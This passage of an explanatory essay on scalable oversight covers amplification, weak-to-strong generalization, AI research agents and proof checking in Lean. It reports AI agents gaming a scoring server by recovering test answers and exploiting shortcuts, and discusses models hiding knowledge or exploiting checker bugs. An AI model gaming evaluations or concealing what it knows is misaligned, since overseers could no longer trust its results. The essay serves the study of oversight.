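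One of the false claims about the film reviews, for example, was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from remarks scattered through the review but not from any short quotation. In another review, a long paragraph conveyed approval although no single sentence in it did. Ought lists ambiguous or indirect evidence as a cause in six of the twelve cases where judges rejected a true claim.

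Christiano and colleagues defend the premise by pointing out that organisations often outperform individuals, and that copies of a model have advantages over employees. The copies have no office politics or conflicting preferences, and they can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel. The collaboration also does not have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model can learn from the group, and the next group starts from a higher level. Fifty such gains in a row would multiply performance by more than 100.

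That calculation assumes the gains continue. The loop stops when a group of copies does no better than a single copy, which could happen at a modest level. The defence also relies on the distilled model to absorb concepts that a person cannot absorb in fifteen minutes. This is possible because a trained model keeps what it has learned between calls, which also makes small experiments with people a rather harsh test. But the model can learn only from what an earlier group produced.

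A more radical reply is that any computation, including whatever computation a physicist's brain performs over ten years, consists of tiny steps that a clerk could carry out with pencil and paper, so a large enough tree of clerks could reach any insight that a computation can reach. This is correct in principle. But a clerk who writes down symbols according to a rule does not know whether they belong to a theory of supersymmetry or to a plan to deceive the clerks' employer. Using such clerks removes the reason for trusting the tree, which was that the people doing the work understood it.

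The dispute is therefore about whether hard questions can be split into parts that are small but still meaningful to whoever handles them. Many clearly can, but some apparently can't, and the difficulties with the film reviews arose in texts only about a page long.

### How errors add up

Even if a problem is split into steps perfectly, the answer can still be wrong if the steps are unreliable. Suppose an answer requires 100 correct steps, and each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct. The chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

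Now suppose three copies attempt each step and we take the majority answer. A step goes wrong only if at least two of the three attempts do, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. All 100 steps then succeed with probability 0.97. With eleven attempts per step, a chain of 100 million steps succeeds with probability 0.96.

All of this depends on the errors being independent. If the three copies always make the same mistakes, voting leaves the chance at 0.37. If half of the errors come from steps that mislead every copy and the other half are independent, three votes raise the chance to only 0.60, and no number of votes can raise it above 0.61.

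Copies of one model have the same training and are likely to share many mistakes. People also share mistakes. Ought counted nine false claims that passed one of its cut-offs, which required roughly three quarters of the judges to accept every step, so a simple majority vote would have passed them too. In eight of the nine, judges had overlooked that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad about the worldwide distribution of a film's political statement. The subclaims showed that the reviewer was glad about the film's distribution, but not that the politics was the reason.

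Where a direct check exists, it works better than a vote because it can catch an impossible answer even if every copy gives that answer. In Christiano and colleagues' network puzzle, the algorithm asks for the next point on the shortest path and then tests whether that point is a neighbour of the starting point. If it isn't, the algorithm returns a question mark instead of a distance.

Small errors also damage some arguments more than others. In the chain of 100 steps, lowering the reliability of each step from 99% to 97% cuts the chance of success from 0.37 to 0.05. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol against dishonest splits, which turn an easy question into parts too hard for anyone to check. Their guarantee that an honest system can get a correct answer accepted holds only if the question has a stable split,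 where small changes in the probabilities of the parts have no large effect on the conclusion. They concede that some questions may split into solvable parts only in unstable ways.

### What each distillation must preserve

The argument for trusting the final model is an induction. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* requires that a group of trustworthy copies under human direction is trustworthy, and that a model trained to imitate a trustworthy group is trustworthy. If both conditions hold in every round and the first model is trustworthy, so is the last. A failure in any round can spread to all later rounds, because each new group consists of copies of the previous round's model.

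An attractive feature of the induction is that the supervisor in each round, a human working with many copies of the current model, is stronger than the model being trained. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the model was always less accurate than the group it imitated. If the scheme works, no weak reasoner ever has to supervise a much stronger one, so it avoids the mismatch between the five-year-old and the adult in Hinton's analogy.

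Ability can nevertheless grow while trustworthiness declines. Training compares answers, so a drop in ability tends to show up as worse answers. A drop in trustworthiness may not, because two models can give the same answers in training and behave differently on a question that training never included. Similarly, it is easy to test that a program sorts a payroll correctly, but much harder to test that it does nothing else. Christiano and colleagues expect that a trained model may solve a task in a completely different way from how the human divided it, and they count this flexibility as an advantage. But it also means that the distilled model need not keep the human's reasons.

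Random errors tend to average out when a model learns from many answers, but systematic errors remain. A large tree can also create new systematic errors, even if everyone in it is honest. Among a million answers, some will be wrong but persuasive, and people higher up the tree are more likely to pass those on than unpersuasive wrong ones.

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers the opposite possibility, that a model trained to imitate a stronger model's outputs might not inherit its bad intentions. Such imitation can reproduce most or all of the stronger model's performance with little compute. But if imitation can lose bad traits while keeping ability, it can presumably lose good ones too. Traits can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues had a model with a preference for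 owls write lists of numbers that contained no reference to owls. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, provided that both had started from the same base model.

The induction also needs a trustworthy model to start from. Imitating a competent person for fifteen minutes, well enough to preserve that person's judgement and honesty, may require a model that is already very capable. If that model can hide things from the person it imitates, the first round contains the problem the scheme was meant to avoid.

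## Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

Amplification aims to keep the supervisor ahead of the model it trains. If it fails, people will have to train models that are already better than they are, using labels that contain mistakes. Such a model might learn the mistakes too and end up no better than its supervisors.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested this with a small language model in the human's place. In nearly every setting, the strong model outperformed the small one that had labelled its training data, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization. This result refutes the popular claim that a student never outperforms a weaker teacher, at least when strength means task performance. It is harder to say whether people could supervise superhuman AI in this way.

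### The set-up and its measure

The experiment needs a task with known correct answers and three rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on one task:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor, and it then labels a fresh set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

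The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches its ceiling, the accuracy it achieves when trained on correct labels. In one of Burns and colleagues' tests, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A student built on a much better vision model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so its PGR was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42. A student can have a higher PGR and still be less accurate. A less capable student reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was 0.58.

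### Three families of tasks

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 language datasets of yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects, PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors. For the largest students, it was often above 0.5.

On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap.

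The third task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. Developers use such predictors, called reward models, to train chatbots on human ratings. PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. This was the worst of the three results, on the task closest to how companies align their models. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human ratings will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

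A different remedy helped each family of tasks. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before, helped in chess but did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward models. PGR for reward models rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student first trained on the text of the conversations without any ratings.

The largest improvement came on the language tasks, from a change to the training objective called the confidence loss. Ordinary training pushes the student's probability for "yes" toward the supervisor's. The confidence loss pushes it toward a mixture:

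target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own rounded answer, rises from 0 to 0.75 early in training. Suppose the supervisor puts the probability of "yes" at 0.30 and the student's answer rounds to 1. The target is then 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep its answer although the label disagrees. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made smaller students slightly worse, which is unsurprising because it reinforces the answer a student already leans toward, right or wrong. The rounding also uses the fact that about half of the correct answers were "yes", and a real supervisor may not know that proportion for its own task.

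### How a student can beat its teacher

Suppose the correct answer to each of three questions is 10, and the teacher answers 9, 10 and 14. The student can only give the same answer to every question. Trained to minimize squared error on the teacher's labels, it answers 11, their average. Against the correct answers, the teacher's mean squared error is (1 + 0 + 16) / 3, or about 5.7, while the student's is 1. The student does better because it cannot reproduce the scatter in the labels. It still inherits the teacher's average error, so if the teacher had answered 11 every time, the student would have done no better than the teacher.

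Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this. Let *f* be the true function, *w* the teacher and *s* the student, and let d(*a*, *b*) be the average squared difference between two functions. The theorem makes three assumptions about the class of functions that the student can learn:

- The student ends up as the function in the class that is closest to the teacher.
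- The class is convex, so any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it. Linear functions have this property, and so does the common practice of freezing a network and training only its last layer.
- The class contains the truth.

Then

d(*s*, *f*) ≤ d(*w*, *f*) − d(*s*, *w*).

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, which is Charikar and colleagues' term for the student's disagreement with the teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

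The proof uses ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ for the average product of two functions, so d(*a*, *b*) = ⟨*a* − *b*, *a* − *b*⟩.

1. Start at *s* and move a small fraction *t* of the way toward *f*. Because the class is convex and contains both, it also contains the new point, *s* + *t*(*f* − *s*).
2. This point cannot be closer to *w* than *s* is, because *s* is the closest in the class. Expanding the squares gives −2*t*⟨*w* − *s*, *f* − *s*⟩ + *t*²d(*s*, *f*) ≥ 0.
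3. Divide by *t* and let *t* shrink to zero. This leaves ⟨*w* − *s*, *f* − *s*⟩ ≤ 0, so the angle at *s* between the directions to the teacher and to the truth is at least 90 degrees.
4. Expanding the teacher's error gives d(*w*, *f*) = d(*w*, *s*) + d(*s*, *f*) − 2⟨*w* − *s*, *f* − *s*⟩. By step 3 the last term adds zero or more, so d(*w*, *f*) ≥ d(*w*, *s*) + d(*s*, *f*), which rearranges to the bound.

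In the example with three questions, the misfit is (4 + 1 + 9) / 3 = 14/3, and subtracting it from the supervisor's error of 17/3 gives the student's error of 1. Charikar and colleagues also found that the gain roughly equalled the misfit in simulations and in predicting molecular properties such as solubility.

The misfit can be computed even on questions that nobody can grade, but the bound on the student's improvement holds only if the student's class contains the truth, or comes close enough that the extra error terms are small. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the one with the better internal representation taught the worse one, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two situations that differ only in the truth. The teachers, the students and all the unlabelled data are identical, so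 no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two situations, yet the same student's squared error is 1 higher than its teacher's in the first and 3 lower in the second.

Later work relaxes the other assumptions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the bound to classification. They also replace the convex class with mixtures of *k* models, which adds an error term that vanishes as *k* grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) argues that it is unclear why fine-tuning should lead to the closest function in the class. In its own analysis, a larger student has a smaller misfit in some settings, and does not necessarily gain more.

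A student can also improve on its teacher without being stronger. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear models in which student and teacher have the same capacity and training rule. The student can still outperform its teacher, but only with an intermediate number of teacher labels, because it learns too little from too few and reproduces the teacher's noise if given too many. In the limit of unlimited labels, a student flexible enough to copy its teacher exactly will do so, making both the misfit and the gain zero. In all these results, the student improves on its teacher because something prevents it from copying the teacher completely.

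### Eliciting what the student already represents

The bound assumes that the student can learn the correct labels. Language models probably can because of pretraining. Burns and colleagues suggest that a model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to indicate which of the many things the model represents is relevant. Similarly, a beginner who sorts fifty chess positions into good and bad for White, and gets a third of them wrong, can still show a grandmaster what the question is. Getting a model to use what it already represents is called elicitation.

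Some of the evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that read an answer off a model's internal activity. On a set of language tasks, probes trained on correct answers were 72% accurate, compared with 82% for a model fully fine-tuned on correct answers. Burns and colleagues found that first fine-tuning the model on weak labels, some of which were wrong, made the correct answers easier to read from its internal activity, raising the accuracy of such probes to 78%.

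Elicitation also inflates PGR. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports the untrained student's score as well as the three scores used to calculate PGR. In one case, the teacher averaged 43.1% on five multiple-choice tests. The student, a model with about thirteen times as many parameters, scored 73.8% before any fine-tuning, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels and 81.2% after training on correct ones. Its PGR was therefore 0.83, but the untrained student, which had seen none of the teacher's labels, would have scored 0.81. Training on the weak labels produced only 12% of the improvement that training on correct labels did.

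If weak supervision works by elicitation, it should fail on a model with little pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using smaller models to supervise 154 pretraining checkpoints of one model and 317 of another. The first model failed to beat its supervisor at roughly the first fifteen checkpoints, but succeeded at later ones until its gains eventually levelled off. The accuracy of a linear probe at each checkpoint predicted success better than the standard measure of pretraining progress did. The tests covered only preferences for helpful and harmless answers.

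Yao and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler learner that must find one hidden direction in a high-dimensional space. It makes essentially no progress from a random starting direction, even with correct labels. If it starts close enough to the right direction, training on weak labels moves it closer until the supervisor's bias prevents further improvement. The proof guarantees success only when the learner starts within a few degrees of the target, but in simulations about 50 degrees was close enough.

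*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes less about the starting point. In its model, pretraining has only narrowed the search to a small region that contains the right direction, and the teacher's outputs are enough to find it. The number of examples needed depends on the size of that region rather than the whole space. The final error still has a minimum that depends partly on the teacher's accuracy.

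These theorems show that elicitation can work in principle, but the settings they assume are very different from a real language model. Yao and colleagues represent pretraining by a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the data vary most, and they assume this direction is already near the right one. Awano and Suzuki study two-layer networks whose inputs mostly follow a bell curve. Neither result helps determine whether a given model represents the answer to a given question.

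### AI agents work on the problem

Because PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, the problem suits automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor and the student were small open models from Alibaba, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters respectively. Their task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

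Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using a total of 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the weak labels that best fitted the student's own representation of the examples, for instance by matching the labels of similar examples. Another reached 0.93 partly by rewarding the student for confident judgments that stayed the same when the two chatbot answers swapped places. Both methods use the student's existing knowledge to correct the supervisor's errors, as the elicitation account would suggest.

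The comparison with the researchers is uneven, because the agents had far more working time and could invent new methods. More importantly, the agents found good methods for learning from weak labels with the help of a server that held the correct answers. They could submit predictions to it as often as they liked and get back a PGR. A real weak supervisor has no such server. If people knew the correct answers to the questions they wanted a superhuman model to answer, they could train it on those answers.

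Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions made the test set more like a practice set. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best on it. Others recovered individual test answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score went up.

In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student choose it, which made the supervisor unnecessary. In programming, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and after they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. According to Anthropic's April 2026 summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the team detected and disqualified such entries.

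Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and programming, changing the settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in programming, where the student guesses it relied on were much less accurate.

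The team also tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's publicly released model. The method had reached 0.78 in the original setting, but here the score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that the one simple way they tried of drawing out the model's own judgements was too crude. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular datasets and models.

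### When the supervisor is human

Weak labels can align a superhuman model only if the model already represents the right answer and does not learn to copy the supervisor's errors. The second condition is harder to meet. In 2022 Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it has worked out, even when nobody can check. They worried that the model might instead become a "human simulator" and predict what a person would say.

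Suppose people label computer programs as safe or unsafe and always miss a certain kind of flaw. A model that reports whether a program is safe and a model that predicts the human label will agree on every program without that flaw. On programs with the flaw, the model that predicts the human label fits the labels better. The labels alone therefore never favour the model that reports actual safety. Any advantage for that model must come from something else, such as a limited number of examples or the difficulty of predicting human mistakes.

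Burns and colleagues tested how much it matters whether the supervisor's errors are hard to copy. They first built a supervisor from a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could easily reproduce its errors, and the student improved little on it. The student did much better than its labels when they scattered the same number of errors at random. They also wrote the supervisor's opinion into each question, so that the student needed no skill to copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence loss from about 0.8 to 0.05.

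In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but those students had never trained on the mistakes of small language models, whereas future models will probably have trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues name this as one of two main ways their set-up is easier than the real problem.

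The other is that pretraining data already contained people's answers to many of the test questions, at least indirectly. A superhuman model may have worked out things that no person wrote down, and these could be harder to elicit. The test with AlexNet partly addresses this, because the student's pretraining included no image labels. Burns and colleagues also assume that the pretrained model has no long-term goals that would lead it to hide what it knows. If it does have such goals, good answers on test questions are weak evidence about its other answers.

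Even without deliberate concealment, the students copied many of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if the student repeated some of its errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct answers.

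Choosing a more accurate supervisor does not guarantee a better student, because the student filters out some kinds of error and inherits others. Li and Cai give an example of two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. Their result covers linear learners, but Burns and colleagues also found that, in language models, equally accurate labels with different patterns of error produced very different students.

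People may also be reliable on easy questions and unreliable on hard ones, so they could label only the easy ones and hope the model generalizes to the rest. Burns and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

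A more promising approach is to estimate which weak labels are right. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to do this from the teacher's internal activity, and keep only the labels it rates highest. In one case, the student reached 80.9% with the selected labels, compared with 74.7% with random weak labels, and did almost as well as with correct answers (81.2%). The network had been trained on correct answers to a different multiple-choice test. Such networks generally worked well on new tests of the same format, but worse when the format changed, such as from multiple choice to chess.

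Li and Cai prove a similar result for their linear learners, showing that a few correct labels can be enough to decide how much weight to give each supervisor. The number of labels needed depends on how many supervisors there are rather than on how complex the student is. Both methods still need someone who can tell whether at least some answers to closely related questions are correct.

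## Checking an answer that one could not have found

For many problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He reportedly said that finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check the multiplication in an hour.

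A number's factors are a certificate, a short piece of evidence that makes an answer easy to check. Every "yes" answer to an NP problem, such as whether a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, has a certificate. If NP is larger than P, as nearly everyone in the field believes, a polynomial-time checker can confirm some answers that it could not have found in polynomial time.

For mathematical proofs, the gap does not depend on that belief. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide which statements a theory like Peano arithmetic proves, provided the theory is consistent. But a simple program can check any given proof in a time that depends on the proof's length.

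For problems in NP, nobody knows how much harder it is to find an answer than to check one. The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, implies that some of these problems take exponentially many steps. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-discovered results that reportedly refute it. Even if the hypothesis is false, the gap could be enormous. An algorithm that needed 2 to the power √*n* steps would refute the hypothesis, but with *n* = 10,000 it would take about 40,000 years on a machine performing a billion billion steps a second.

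### A test with coin tosses

A checker that accepts a small risk of error can sometimes work without a certificate. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to do this for the product of two square matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry of the product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second, so the schoolbook method for two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications.

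Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose someone claims that the answer is *C*, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The test goes like this:

1. Toss a coin for each column to get a list *r* of zeros and ones, such as (1, 1).
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, which gives (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15).
3. Multiply *A* by the result, which gives (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93).
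4. Multiply *C* by *r*, which gives (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94). The two lists differ, so *C* is wrong.

The list (0, 1) also exposes the error, while (1, 0) and (0, 0) miss it. The test catches any wrong answer with a probability of at least one half. This is because, once all the coins have landed except the one for a column of *C* with a wrong entry, changing that last coin changes the difference between the two lists, so the lists can match for at most one of its two sides.

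A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes 20 independent rounds with a probability of at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Each round of checking takes at most three million, so 20 rounds take about a seventeenth as many. With 10,000 rows, the fraction is 1/167. Faster methods of multiplying matrices exist, but none known takes as few as about *n*² steps, where *n* is the number of rows.

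A weak checker can catch a far stronger cheat here only because the cheat has to commit to an answer before the coin tosses determine *r*. Anyone who knew in advance that *r* would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of *C* without being caught.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows of a type of short certificate that can prove every unsolvable Sudoku unsolvable. An interactive proof replaces the certificate with a conversation between a strong, untrusted prover and a weak verifier who tosses coins. The protocol is complete if an honest prover can get true claims accepted. It is sound if the verifier rejects false claims with high probability, whatever the prover does.

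In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published a protocol, now called sum-check, that lets a prover demonstrate how many solutions a puzzle has. Consider a tiny puzzle: choose 0 or 1 for each of *x*, *y* and *z* so that at least one of *x* and *y* is 1, and *z* is 1 whenever *x* is. The polynomial

g(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(1 − *x* + *xz*)

equals 1 for every solution and 0 for every other choice. Adding up its values over all eight choices therefore counts the solutions, and the total is 4. The protocol does its arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime, here 101.

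Suppose the prover falsely claims that there are 5 solutions. The first round has three steps:

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial s(*x*) that results from adding up g over *y* and *z* only. The true one is 2 + *x* − *x*².
2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed total. The true polynomial gives 2 + 2 = 4, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 2 + 2*x* − *x*², which gives 2 + 3 = 5.
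3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and substitutes it for *x*. The false polynomial gives −78, which has remainder 23, and the true one gives −88, which has remainder 13. The prover must now defend the claim that g(10, *y*, *z*) adds up to 23, which is also false.

Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two of the 101 numbers, so the prover rarely gets away with a lie in this round. The next two rounds replace *y* and *z* in the same way. The verifier then has a claim about the value of g at a single point, which it can check by computing the value itself. Over the three rounds, the prover's chance of getting away with a lie is at most 6/101, or about 6%, and a larger prime makes it negligible. With 100 variables, the sum would have 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the conversation would have only 100 rounds.

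A prover can use the protocol to show that a puzzle has no solutions. Later in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to games. A player can force a win if there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on. Shamir turned each "there is" into something like a sum and each "for every" into a product, with extra steps to keep the degrees small. He proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those that a machine can solve with polynomial memory, a theorem usually written IP = PSPACE. So a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of who wins the game of filling an *n*-by-*n* board.

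### Delegating a computation

Shamir's honest prover may need exponential time, which no real machine has. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed a protocol for jobs that are long but feasible. It represents the job as layers of simple logical operations, each working on the results of the one before. The prover states the final output. Sum-check then converts a claim about one layer into a claim about the previous layer, until the claim concerns only the input, which the verifier has.

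In the version restated in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the verifier's work grows with the length of the input plus the number of layers, apart from factors that depend on the logarithm of the number of operations. For example, a computation might apply a trillion operations, in 100 layers, to a million bits of input. The prover performs the trillion operations and some more for the proof. The verifier's work depends on the input length and the number of layers, and on the number of operations only through its logarithm, which is about 40. The operations must follow a regular pattern, because otherwise the verifier would have to read a description as long as the computation itself.

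The saving disappears when each step must wait for the previous one, because the computation then has as many layers as steps. Cryptographic protocols avoid this and are already widely used in blockchains, but they are sound only against provers too weak to break the cryptography. That assumption is awkward when the prover is stronger than its verifier. Guan and colleagues question whether relying on it to oversee AI is prudent, since results discovered by AI increasingly challenge such assumptions.

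### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A very large practical example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026 and found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, implies a very precise estimate of how many prime numbers there are below a given size. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Reading one line every five seconds without a break would take more than two and a half years.

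The proof assistant Lean accepts a proof only after a small program called the kernel has checked every step against fixed rules. The kernel can't come up with mathematical ideas, so it could never have found the proof itself. It applies the same checks whether a person, a program or an AI wrote the proof.

One day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and that several independently written checkers had accepted it. The checkers ran on an inert export of the proof, so that any malicious code in the source files could not interfere. The export is 62 gigabytes, and the fastest checker checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, according to the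 log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second kernel accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on. On 25 November a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels also accepted.

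Understanding the proof took longer than checking it. Mathematicians knew the theorem was true before anyone had written a complete account that a person could read. Rubinstein also wrote a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November still reduced the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it did not prove.

### What a proof checker leaves to trust

Someone who accepts the result without reading the proof still has to trust the wording of the theorem, the axioms and the kernel. The wording is the easiest to overlook. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible-looking attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. This statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no valid proof of it could exist. A mistake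 that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line of Lean: if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The line uses definitions from Mathlib, which experts had vetted before the proof existed. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that line.

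Other theorems are much harder to state. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to the Xena blog, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 290 of them with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

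Checking the axioms is simpler, because Lean can list the ones that a theorem depends on. If someone had slipped in the hypothesis itself as an axiom, the list would have included it. Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard axioms. A person who rejects those would also have to reject most of modern mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that logicians have shown how to translate between a logic of this kind and ordinary set theory, given some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets.

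The kernel has failed before. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the conjecture that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. The official kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the failure to a check that the kernel skipped on one unusual kind of definition. A second checker did make that check, but Kumar's repository had passed a week-old copy of it with an unrelated bug, and the false proof contained an expression that got past both checkers. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues fixed the kernel within an hour of receiving a short report of the flaw.

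This matters more when the prover is strong. An honest mathematician who makes a mistake is very unlikely to hit the one spot that a checker misses, but a capable system could search for it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that its author has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. He still built a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Claude wrote most of the code and the proof under his supervision.

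Lean's official kernel checked that formal proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Con-leche could also go wrong if the compiler that turns it into machine code has a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a copy in another programming language, which reduces this risk because two unrelated compilers are unlikely to share a bug. The part that people must still trust is small, and they can inspect it at leisure before any particular proof arrives.

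### When the answer depends on judgement

All these methods need a formally specified problem, but many questions people want to ask an AI depend on human judgement, which theorists model as an oracle. Sum-check does not work with such an oracle. Suppose a computation asks a lawyer about contract clauses, each encoded as zeros and ones. The verifier's random substitutions would replace those zeros and ones with numbers like 10, and the question would no longer describe any clause.

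Other protocols with a single prover face a more general obstacle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, prove that some computations that query an oracle with random answers cannot be checked efficiently. The verifier must query the oracle about as many times as the original computation did, even if it can exchange messages with the prover and assume that the prover has limited computing power.

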